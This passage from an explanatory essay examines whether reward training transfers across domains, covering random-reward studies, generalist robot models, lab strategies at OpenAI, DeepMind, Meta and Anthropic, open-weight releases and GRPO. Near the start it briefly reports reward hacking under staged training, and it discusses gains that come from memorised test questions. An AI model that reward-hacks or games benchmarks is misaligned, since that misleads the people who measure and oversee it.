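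NVIDIA has reported similar results with larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable than training in stages, with better overall results and less reward hacking. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 21 kinds of environment, including mathematics, code, safety and chat. Training on all of them together produced steady gains, while training on only one caused severe losses on other benchmarks.

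Training doesn't have to stay broad throughout. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), joint reinforcement learning provided the starting point for specialised teacher models. Training a strong model on a narrow domain can also improve its performance in others. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) found that practice on questions about PDF documents raised the score on AutomationBench by 8.0 points, though the practice used none of the software tools that AutomationBench requires. That result comes from benchmarks chosen as headlines, so it doesn't rule out losses on other tasks.

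These findings support training breadth mainly as protection against forgetting, which is valuable whether or not the skills improve each other.

### Does reward training teach anything new?

If reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities from pretraining, a gain in mathematics after logic practice doesn't show that logic taught the model mathematics. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. A measure called pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. With independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance is

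pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems in one attempt. With 128 attempts, it has about a 92% chance on each. If reinforcement learning raises the one-attempt chance to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, the model becomes more reliable, averaging 30% with one attempt, but its average with 128 attempts falls to about 50% because it can now solve only one of the problems.

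Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the gap. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the problems.

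Part of the explanation is that GRPO learns nothing from problems the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that these are the problems that require new methods, and that training on a suitable sequence of problems can overcome the limitation.

The pattern isn't universal, either. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the test on AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but the 32-billion-weight base model never did. On logic-grid puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining data, the trained models of both sizes solved problems that their base models couldn't. This fits their finding that models mostly needed training on logic data to improve at logic.

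#### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with rewards assigned at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers added 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer inside the required box added 13.8. In Llama and OLMo models, random rewards had little effect or made performance worse.

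Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the clipping step in GRPO, which they argue favours whatever the model is already likely to do. Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems by writing Python code without running it. It wrote code in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

Answering in code more often can't explain the whole gain. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, raising the share of code answers from 65% to 90% would have increased overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, which is about 8 of the 21.4 points gained.

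Leaked test questions may account for some of the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the remainder exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They also found that the base model did much better without Qwen's chat template, so part of its apparent progress was adaptation to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu think claims of better reasoning should at least require beating the base model with ordinary worked examples in its prompt.

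Leaks don't fully explain the results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used generated problems and copies of an OLMo model saved at different points in its original training. Random rewards did almost nothing for early copies, but some runs improved greatly when they started from copies saved after the developers had begun adding curated, task-focused data. In one comparison, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 57.0%, but the average gain was only 13.7 points, so this would be an unreliable way to train a model.

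Mao and colleagues also found two copies that both scored 3.5% at the start. With correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. The difference must have come from their earlier training, although it did not show in their starting scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations for random-reward gains and treats the question as open.

For the experiments on transfer, the size of this effect matters more than its mechanism. If random rewards can add 21 points in mathematics, then gains of 18 to 24 points from training on science, logic or puzzles are weak evidence that those subjects taught the model mathematics. A fair test would include a copy of the model trained on the same problems with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs that Qwen3-8B, a close relative of the model in *When Domains Interact*, had also memorised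 test questions.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) similarly reports that training on open-ended chat requests, scored by a reward model, improved performance in mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. Transfer from mathematics to open-ended answers was weaker, since those answers improved most with open-ended prompts and a reward model.

Drawing out existing knowledge is still useful, since most people want a correct answer on the first attempt, not somewhere among 128 attempts. But if reward training mainly does this, varied pretraining data matters more for general ability than varied reward training, except in domains that the pretraining data barely covers. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion weights and fairly short training runs. Leading laboratories use far more reinforcement learning, which may teach models much more.

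### Generalist agents and robots

A language model's pretraining text covers almost any subject it is later trained on, but no comparable dataset of robot movements exists. Robots also differ in their arms, cameras and controls, so data from one may not suit another. Combining data from different robots could improve learning a great deal or cause a lot of interference.

DeepMind's Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022), was an early attempt to train one network on very different tasks. The network, a transformer with 1.2 billion weights, played Atari games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It learned by imitating recorded behaviour rather than by reinforcement learning. It reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks.

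Gato showed that one set of weights can hold many skills, but this alone does not show that the skills help each other. When researchers tested Gato on tasks excluded from its training, the earlier training helped with some of them but not with the Atari game Boxing, which looks quite unlike the other games.

The Open X-Embodiment project (2023) tested transfer between robots more directly. Researchers from 21 institutions pooled over a million recordings of 22 types of robot. They trained RT-1-X, a fairly small model, on a mixture of this data and compared it with the methods individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. For laboratories with little data, RT-1-X's average success rate was 50% higher than that of their own methods.

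Where data was plentiful, pooling data from different robots lowered the small model's success rate. On Google's own robot, the model succeeded 92% of the time when trained on that robot's data alone and 73% when trained on the mixture. RT-2-X, a much larger model that had also learned from text and pictures on the web, reached 91% with the mixture. The small model's drop therefore seems to have been largely due to its limited capacity, although web data may also have helped RT-2-X.

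RT-2-X also gained skills from other robots' data. On tasks that were missing from the Google robot's data but present in another robot's, it succeeded about three times as often as its predecessor, RT-2. Removing the other robot's data eliminated much of this advantage. This is stronger evidence of transfer than most of the language results, because the researchers could identify where the skills came from.

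Newer models combine more kinds of data. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained π0.5 (2025) to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The model had only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing household work, and 97.6% of the examples in its first training stage came from other sources, including stationary robots, other types of robots, and pictures with text from the web.

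The company then removed one data source at a time. The model did significantly worse at household tasks without the data from other robot types, and also without the data that stationary robots had collected in many homes. Removing the web data made no significant difference on those tasks, but it made the model worse at following instructions about unfamiliar objects. A single average score could have hidden the value of the web data.

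The Toyota Research Institute ran one of the more careful tests of transfer in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Robot trials are noisy, and an evaluator who knows which model is running may set up the objects more favourably, so the institute randomised the order of the models and hid their identities. Models first trained on almost 1,700 hours of varied robot data needed three to five times less data to learn a new task than models that started from scratch. This comparison doesn't count the initial 1,700 hours, which are worth collecting only if the model goes on to learn many tasks.

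Human video would be a far cheaper source of training data than robot recordings if robots could learn from it. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), by researchers working with Physical Intelligence, added video of people doing tasks to a robot model's training. The researchers then tested the model in situations that appeared only in the human video, such as a new way of sorting objects. The human video nearly doubled performance in these situations when the earlier robot training was varied enough, but hardly helped when that training had little variety.

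The researchers suggest that a model trained on many robots learns to represent movements independently of the body making them, so video of human hands can serve as data from one more kind of body. If this is right, the value of one data source depends on how many others the model has already learned from, and an experiment that adds human video to a model trained on few robots would wrongly suggest that the video is useless.

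## What happened at laboratories that spread or narrowed their research

Comparing laboratories that made different choices is the closest substitute for an experiment on research breadth. A robotics company can train a model without one source of data and measure the effect, but nobody can rerun OpenAI's history with the robotics team it closed in 2020. OpenAI has narrowed its research several times, Google DeepMind has kept many lines of research going, Meta ran a broad laboratory and then reorganised it, and Anthropic has concentrated on language models from the beginning. These companies also differ in money, chips, staff and management, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of breadth.

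### OpenAI's first exit from robotics

OpenAI's research was broad at first. The company's 2016 plan included a robot that could do basic housework, and it also worked on games and reinforcement learning, according to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026).

OpenAI's best-known robot was a five-fingered hand that learned to solve a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI trained the control program in simulation, varying the friction, the weight of objects and other conditions so that it could control a real hand that matched none of the simulations exactly. After the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice, the best version unscrambled the cube in about 20% to 60% of attempts, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. OpenAI's work on games also helped the robotics team, which reused the reinforcement learning code behind OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game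 Dota 2.

In October 2020 OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research. Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder, later said that a shortage of data had held the team back, and he estimated that pretraining gave models "IQ points" 100 times more cheaply. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, were producing faster progress.

Later events support OpenAI's decision to close its robotics team. ChatGPT appeared two years later, and OpenAI is still one of the leading developers of general-purpose AI. But GPT-3 was already out when the team closed, so OpenAI was moving toward a line of research that had shown results, which is easier than picking one in advance.

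OpenAI also kept using what it had learned when its research was broader. For instance, PPO and preference learning both began in its work on games and simulations. That work did not require a physical robot hand, so OpenAI could perhaps have gained most of the benefit for language models without building one.

Zaremba said he believed strongly in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued with it. The closure is therefore evidence that robotics looked like a slow route to AGI in 2020, but only weak evidence about the quality of the research.

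### The end of Sora

OpenAI later broadened its research again. In 2024 it introduced the video generator Sora, in February, and announced a partnership with Figure, which makes humanoid robots. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, dates OpenAI's second robotics team to 2024, while The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* dates it to January 2025.

The case for Sora was partly scientific. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) argued that systems able to simulate the world would be critical for training AI that deeply understands it. Earlier video models tended to make every action succeed, so a basketball that missed the hoop might jump into it anyway, while in Sora 2 it bounced off the backboard. A robot that plans by predicting the results of its actions needs a model that can predict failures as well as successes.

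On March 24, 2026, less than six months after releasing Sora 2, OpenAI announced that it would close the product. Brockman explained that computing was the main reason, but Sora was also doing badly as a business. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that downloads had fallen 45% by January and that a planned $1 billion investment by Disney would not go ahead. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, video attracted fewer paying subscribers than business and coding applications. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) noted that closing Sora removed a source of copyright and safety disputes.

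*Kevin Weil and Bill Peebles exit OpenAI* puts Sora's losses from computing at about $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. Public estimates from 2025 had OpenAI spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, so closing Sora saved roughly the equivalent of 6–7% of that. This is enough to fund a good deal of additional research on GPT models, but too little to explain most of their progress in 2026.

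OpenAI was already favouring language models before it closed Sora. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that its researchers have to apply to top executives for computing power. People close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models often got none, or too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, pointed to projects on long-term questions that go beyond any single product. If the complaints were accurate, some ideas may have looked unpromising because nobody ran a large enough experiment. A company that narrows its research this way also loses the evidence it needs to tell whether it narrowed too far.

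At first OpenAI kept part of the research. A spokesperson told Axios that the Sora team would continue to work on simulating the world to advance robotics. Bill Peebles, who had led Sora, left in April, as did Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI's science research group. Other teams absorbed that group's work.

By September Peebles had joined the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg in a startup that planned to train its own video models, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. In October OpenAI was negotiating to let the startup adapt and sell Sora in return for shares. The two sides hadn't settled whether the startup would receive the model's weights, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026).

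If the deal goes through, the field will lose less breadth than OpenAI did. But the startup plans to serve filmmakers, so it has more reason to improve picture quality and editing than to help robots plan. Some of the original scientific aim could be lost even if the model survives.

### General models that control robots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly launched OpenAI Robotics around the beginning of June 2026, with 19 job openings. The company dissolved the team after 166 days. The researchers joined the main research group under Chen, and the hardware staff moved to the Applied organisation, which reports to Brockman. Shao reports that OpenAI still intends to build a humanoid robot and plans to demonstrate it publicly for the first time in 2027.

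OpenAI told Shao that its researchers began the year expecting to base their robotics work on models such as Sora. They changed their minds when general models, including GPT-6 Astra, proved able to control robots directly, so the Sora research that OpenAI had kept for robotics in March mattered much less to its plans by November.

The best published evidence for this change comes from a test by the chip company Nvidia in which simulated robots handle objects. An agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts, compared with 51.0% for specialised robotics models, according to O’Shei (2026) in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*. Astra's result depended partly on software from Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Without that software, Astra scored 66.3%, 宋 reports, still well ahead of the specialised models.

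This strongly supports OpenAI's strategy. Robot data was scarce in 2020, so the company worked on language, and six years later that work produced a model that could also do the robot tasks. A laboratory that kept a large robotics team during those years might have spent a lot of money on models that Astra would now beat.

The comparison is inconclusive because the specialised models probably used far less computing power. They usually have to be small enough to react quickly on a robot's own hardware. O'Shei warns that a very large model in a distant data centre adds delays and stops working when the connection fails, and that results in simulation often don't carry over to real use. He also cites Russ Tedrake of MIT, who points out that robotics companies on factory floors collect site-specific data that general datasets can't reproduce.

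Other companies are still investing in dedicated robot models. 宋 notes that Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 during the 166 days and that Figure planned to train on as many as 100,000 GPUs. Their results on real robots over the next few years will be a better test of OpenAI's decision than the simulated benchmark. OpenAI also had financial reasons to reorganise, since it reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter.

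### Google DeepMind's many lines of research

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google Brain had developed the transformer, and DeepMind was known for AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold. Each had been training its own large language models. After the merger, they pooled their staff and computing power to build a single family of general models, Gemini.

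The merged laboratory covered more subjects than either of the old ones, but it concentrated its language-model work by ending competing projects. Gemini's later success could be due to the wider range of research, the end of the duplication, or the use of more chips for one model.

Google's earlier record suggests that breadth alone is not enough. Google developed the transformer and published the design in 2017. That allowed OpenAI, a much smaller company that had focused heavily on one use of the transformer, to make the first chatbot with a mass audience.

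OpenAI has largely given up video research, but Hassabis has a scientific reason for keeping it. He told Kantrowitz that a model that can generate 10 or 20 seconds of realistic video has some intuitive grasp of how liquids and objects behave. Google's video generator, Veo, could be a step toward robots that imagine several courses of action before choosing one. This is plausible, though Veo's realistic videos don't show that video research has made Gemini better at anything else.

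At Google DeepMind, some lines of research have measurably improved others. In 2023, researchers built RT-2 by taking models that had learned from text and pictures on the web and training them to output robot movements as if they were words. In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1, which had learned only from robot data. RT-2 was also much larger, but size can't explain the whole gain, because a large version trained from scratch on the robot data did very poorly.

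AlphaEvolve, which the laboratory introduced in 2025, combines language models with evolutionary search. The language models propose changes to a program, testing software scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. One of its discoveries was a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication. This made an important piece of Gemini's software 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%, a small but useful gain that would save about $1 million on a $100 million training run.

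Both examples depend on language models, and in RT-2, language and vision improved robotics. That matches the training experiments, in which text helped vision far more than pictures helped text. A broad laboratory can clearly use a strong language model to improve its other research, but it is much less clear how much that research improves the language model. This second effect matters most to someone deciding whether robotics or video is worth funding as a route to general-purpose AI.

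Ideas also passed between Google Brain and DeepMind before they merged. AlphaFold 2, from 2020, relied heavily on attention, which DeepMind could take from published work on translation. Laboratories can therefore exchange ideas without merging, though the exchange may be faster inside one organisation.

Hassabis expects another exchange. He told Kantrowitz that AlphaZero and related game-playing programs may offer clues about how to make models learn continually, though he said nobody has solved this yet. If that works, it would be a better example than AlphaEvolve, because a technique from games would give language models an ability they lack.

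### FAIR, Meta's reorganisation and AMI Labs

Meta, then called Facebook, founded its research laboratory FAIR in 2013, with Yann LeCun as its head. FAIR's staff worked on vision, speech, translation, games and robotics, and published most of their work.

FAIR produced several good examples of exchange between subfields:

- wav2vec 2.0 (2020) took an idea from language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, and applied it to speech. The researchers hid parts of recordings and trained a network to identify what was missing. After 53,000 hours of speech without transcripts, the system needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to get the error rate down to 4.8% of words on clear recordings, with help from a language model.
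- CICERO (2022) combined a language model with strategic planning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Over 40 online games it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than once.
- V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan movements for robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of its training data.

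These successes in speech, games and robotics don't show that FAIR's breadth gave Meta better general-purpose models, and Meta's management evidently wasn't satisfied with the connection between FAIR's research and those models. FAIR researchers built the first LLaMA language model, released in February 2023, but that month Meta set up a separate group for generative AI products, which took over later versions. Llama 4 was poorly received in April 2025. That summer Meta put its AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. In October it cut about 600 jobs from its AI teams, including some at FAIR.

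LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. His Paris-based startup, AMI Labs, raised $1 billion in its first funding round, according to Dina. It is developing the kind of world model he had worked on at FAIR, so this research has continued outside Meta in a more focused company.

Other researchers have made moves similar to LeCun's. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes several who have started companies to build world models, including Fei-Fei Li, who earlier worked on ImageNet, and Louis Castricato, who gave up his doctoral research on language models because he thought the fundamental work was done. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* reports that David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind to start a company for learning in simulations,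 and that Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, also left to start a company.

Large companies are concentrating on language models, but some people who disagree with this focus are finding investors elsewhere, so the field is broader than the research at its biggest laboratories. Small companies still have less computing power, and it is too early to judge AMI by its results.

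Meta's models fell behind after the company had moved language models out of FAIR, its research laboratory, and put product teams in charge of them. That timing casts doubt on the common view that Meta's record is a warning about broad laboratories. Breadth could have distracted Meta, or the separation could have cut the product teams off from useful research. Staff losses could also explain the decline, since two researchers who worked on LLaMA left in 2023 to help found Mistral, a French competitor.

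### Anthropic's concentration on language, code and agents

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has concentrated on language models, programming and agents ever since. Axios credits the company's "tight focus" on coding tools with winning over developers first and other users later.

Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI fell behind in this area because it had invested less in making its models useful with the messy code that companies have, though they did very well in programming competitions. Around the middle of 2025, OpenAI created a team to find the gaps and build training environments closer to real work. Brockman thought in April 2026 that it had caught up.

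According to Brockman, OpenAI already had a large programme on coding but trained its models on the wrong sort of coding problem. OpenAI was still developing Sora during this period, so distraction is another possible explanation, though a less specific one. A laboratory can choose the wrong training problems however many research lines it has, and can correct that without closing any of them.

A laboratory with a narrow research focus can also produce a model with wide uses. Anthropic did not need a department for every subject in which Claude is competent, as Claude's result on the invariant subspace problem illustrates. Pretraining on text from every subject gives a language model much of its range, and computers can check answers in coding and mathematics, but neither advantage extends to physical tasks such as folding laundry.

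Anthropic's narrow research focus also relies on work its staff did before they joined. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Tom Brown, another founder, led the engineering for GPT-3. If Anthropic had started in 2015 with the same focus, it would have had no transformer, PPO or preference learning, and would have had to invent replacements.

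### Comparing the laboratories by score

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index and Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44. The Muse Wonder score is for the standard version, not Muse Wonder Full. On this evidence, Anthropic, which concentrated its research from the start, is well ahead of Meta, which is known for its broad laboratory.

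The index covers the kind of work that Anthropic chose to concentrate on. It doesn't measure video generation, robot control or protein structure prediction, so much of Google DeepMind's and FAIR's work can't affect the result.

The missing subjects are unlikely to reverse a gap of 21 points unless they carry a lot of weight, but they could easily change the order of laboratories whose scores are close. Suppose Artificial Analysis added a robotics category with the same weight as each of the existing four, and Fable scored only 10 in it. Fable's total would fall to 54, but Muse Wonder would still need 94 in robotics to match it. If the company also added video, and Fable scored 10 there too, Muse Wonder would need to average 52 across the two new categories.

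A larger problem is that Muse Wonder's score doesn't measure the old FAIR. Meta released the model in October 2026, more than a year after it began to reorganise its AI work around a new team. A low score could be a late effect of FAIR's breadth, a result of dismantling FAIR, or neither.

### What else differs between laboratories

Comparing these four laboratories can't isolate the effect of breadth, because computing, talent, revenue, management and access to outside ideas also affect the quality of a model. With only four cases and at least five other possible causes, those causes could fully account for the scores without breadth.

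A company's finances also affect how broad its research is. Google's advertising business pays for research that may take ten years to be useful, so its breadth is partly a result of success. OpenAI's losses gave it a reason to close projects. A finding that profitable companies run more research programmes would therefore not be enough to show that the programmes produced the profits.

Studying only famous laboratories makes focus look safer than it is. Rethink Robotics, which also had a narrow focus, making industrial robots, closed after failing to find a buyer, according to VentureBeat. A fair count would include companies that concentrated on a method or market that never worked, but most are hard to find because they left few papers and no models to test.

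Comparing a laboratory with its own past avoids some of these problems, since many of its staff and much of its equipment stay the same. By that standard, OpenAI's exit from robotics in 2020 is the best case for narrowing, and RT-2 is a good case for keeping robotics close to language and vision research. But OpenAI also gained much more computing power and money after 2020, so we can't isolate the effect of leaving robotics by comparing OpenAI with its past.

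Researchers also carry ideas between companies, which makes it hard to tell whose breadth produced a result. Noam Brown worked on CICERO at Meta's FAIR laboratory, then joined OpenAI in 2023 and helped develop its reasoning models. OpenAI benefited from his earlier work on planning in games, which Meta had funded, without running a similar laboratory for board games.

Because laboratories can use each other's published research, narrowing looks better for one company than it would be for everyone. Suppose 20 laboratories each publish one useful vision idea a year. A laboratory that closes its vision group can still use 19 new ideas a year, and it has more money for language models. If all 20 close their vision groups, each saves the same amount, but there are no new vision ideas for any of them to use.

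The loss depends on how much the laboratories duplicate each other. If all 20 would have found the same idea, 19 of them could stop without slowing the field, and the money saved might fund something better. OpenAI's and Anthropic's records don't help to estimate the loss, because Google, Meta and many universities kept doing the research that the two companies left out.

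## What open model releases add to research

A laboratory that borrows a published idea still has to pay for its own training run. If a laboratory also releases its trained model, others can start from that model. This could affect AI research in three ways, which are easy to confuse because a single release can have all three effects.

A release spreads existing capability when people use the model for work that a closed model could already do. Price is the main attraction. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, estimates that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as one-fiftieth of the cost. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open-weight models priced 70–90% below equally capable closed ones.

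An open model release helps trailing laboratories catch up when they build on the model instead of repeating the work. It advances the best available systems only if the open model becomes the best or outsiders use it to discover something that the leading laboratories adopt. Suppose the best model scores 100 on some test and a small laboratory's model scores 70. If someone releases a model that scores 90, the small laboratory can reach 90, but the best score is still 100. The best score rises to 105 only if someone uses the released model to find a five-point improvement and the leading laboratory adopts it.

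Open models may also affect the leading companies through competition. Björkegren cites evidence from one marketplace that the shares of open and closed models change with their relative prices and capabilities. Competition could push the leading companies to work faster, or it could reduce the income that pays for their training runs.

### What outsiders can do with weights alone

An outsider who has a model's weights can run the model, train it further, examine its internal calculations, and keep that exact version for later experiments. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that reproducing a model also takes its training data and code, so outsiders with only the weights can't rerun the training to find out why the model turned out as it did.

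Research on random rewards illustrates the difference. Researchers who suspected that Qwen2.5-Math had been trained on leaked test questions could check only indirectly, because Alibaba hadn't published the model's training data. Mao and colleagues could see at which stage of training random rewards began to work in OLMo, because its developers had published copies of the model saved during training.

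| Task | Weights only | Weights, data, code and recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Run, store or fine-tune the model | Yes | Yes |
| Study its internal calculations | Yes | Yes |
| Check whether it trained on test questions | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Remove one data source and train again | No | Yes, with enough computing |
| Reproduce the whole model | No | Yes, with enough computing |

Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, propose a strict test of full openness. They draw a model's history as a diagram in which points represent text collections, weights and the like, and arrows represent the computations that turn some of these into others. A model passes if every point and arrow leading to it is public. A fine-tuned Qwen model fails however well its makers document their own work, because Qwen's original training data is not public. The tracing has to stop somewhere,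 so Lin and colleagues accept some widely used text collections as starting points.

They also trained a model that passes, a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Most researchers build rerankers on someone else's open-weight model, but this team trained theirs from scratch, using only a handful of GPUs for most of the experiments, and it performed competitively. This shows that fully open research is affordable for a narrow tool. The team deliberately didn't attempt a general-purpose model, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the training of one, even with the full recipe.

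### A model of how records fall

Openness should speed up progress if most improvements are small changes to the best existing solution. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) turned this idea into a mathematical model. They first examined 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine areas, including superconductors, Formula 1 and 385 AI benchmarks. In all nine areas, new records came in bursts separated by long gaps.

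In their model, a solution has many components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its overall performance is a weighted sum of those scores. An innovator can make a fresh start, drawing new random scores for every component, or refine the best existing solution by redrawing one component's score. After a successful refinement, work moves to the next component.

A version with only three equally important components shows why access matters. Suppose the best solution scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Someone who can see it and redraws the last component has a 30% chance of setting a record, since any score above 0.7 raises the total. Without access, they have to draw all three scores anew and have only a 3.6% chance of a total above 2.4.

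In the full model, the number of records after *n* attempts grows roughly as

S(n) ~ p · n/ln n + (1 − p) · ln n

where p is the share of attempts that are refinements. For 1,000 attempts, n/ln n is about 145 and ln n is about 7, so refinements produce nearly all the records. Publishing the best solution lets more people refine it, which raises p and makes records fall faster.

Yin and Wang tested this prediction on 19 programming contests about problems too hard to solve exactly. In the early contests, everyone could see the leading solutions. Later contests hid all solutions for the first two days. Contestants set records about 2.3 times as often when solutions were visible. Within the later contests, they also set records faster after the second day, which is useful evidence because it compares each contest with itself. But some of that increase may have been temporary, because contestants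 suddenly gained access to two days of hidden ideas.

The model also predicts that the record holder has an advantage when solutions stay hidden. The holder's chance of setting the next record should shrink in proportion to 1/ln n, and everyone else's in proportion to 1/n. Between the 1,000th attempt and the 10,000th, the holder's chance would fall by a quarter and the others' by nine tenths. Closed data-science competitions showed this pattern, though record holders may also be better contestants.

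Yin and Wang haven't tested the effect of openness on AI. The AI benchmarks in their data show the same bursts and gaps as the other areas, but they compared open and hidden solutions only in the programming contests. They extend the prediction to AI companies by analogy.

The analogy has several weak points. Contestants could try a new version cheaply, whereas trying to beat the best AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The contests revealed complete programs, so anyone could replace any part, but a release of weights alone doesn't let an outsider replace the training data. Counting records also gives a trivial improvement the same weight as a breakthrough. And a company that has to publish its best model may invest less in the next one, which a contest can't measure. The analogy is a good reason to expect more small improvements from openness, especially full openness, but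 it is little help in predicting how far the best AI systems would advance.

### Which models scientists use

Open-weight models can help research only if researchers use them. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles for language models. Many articles mention a model without using it, so he trained a classifier to identify actual use, and it was right 89% of the time in testing. He also removed statements about using AI to help write a paper. This left 157,446 papers that used language models, published between January 2023 and June 2026.

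About 40% of these papers used a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, and the rest used several. Dunivin treats the first group as a rough stand-in for applied work and the second for research on AI itself. These are the shares of papers that used each family in the first half of 2026:

| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (mostly closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
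| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

GPT's share of papers using a single model family was 80.9% in 2023, so the change has been fast. Open-weight models are now nearly standard in research that compares several models. They are also common in applied work, though fewer than half of applied papers use them.

The growth is mainly in Chinese models. They made up about 60% of the open-weight choices in single-family papers in 2026, while Llama and the French family Mistral lost share. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. Price, language and availability are more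 likely reasons for the difference than a preference for openness, which should also have led Chinese researchers to use more of the other open models. However, the study can't identify motives, and it lacks information about authors' institutions for many papers, more often for those that used open-weight models.

The study counts papers that use open models, which doesn't show how much those models benefit AI research. A sociologist who sorts interview answers with Qwen may do good sociology without improving AI. Many of the papers could have used a closed model instead. The clearest exceptions are experiments that change a model's weights with a new training method, and the best-known research of this kind began with DeepSeek.

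### DeepSeek-R1 and GRPO

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. DeepSeek skipped the usual first stage, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good reasoning, because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried.

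The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had published a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each answer against others to the same question, so it doesn't need PPO's value function, a second network that is often about as large as the language model.

R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. Suppose each part is worth one point and the model writes four answers to a question:

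| Answer | Correct | Right format | Reward | Reward minus average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 2 | +1 | +1.41 |
| B | Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | No | No | 0 | −1 | −1.41 |

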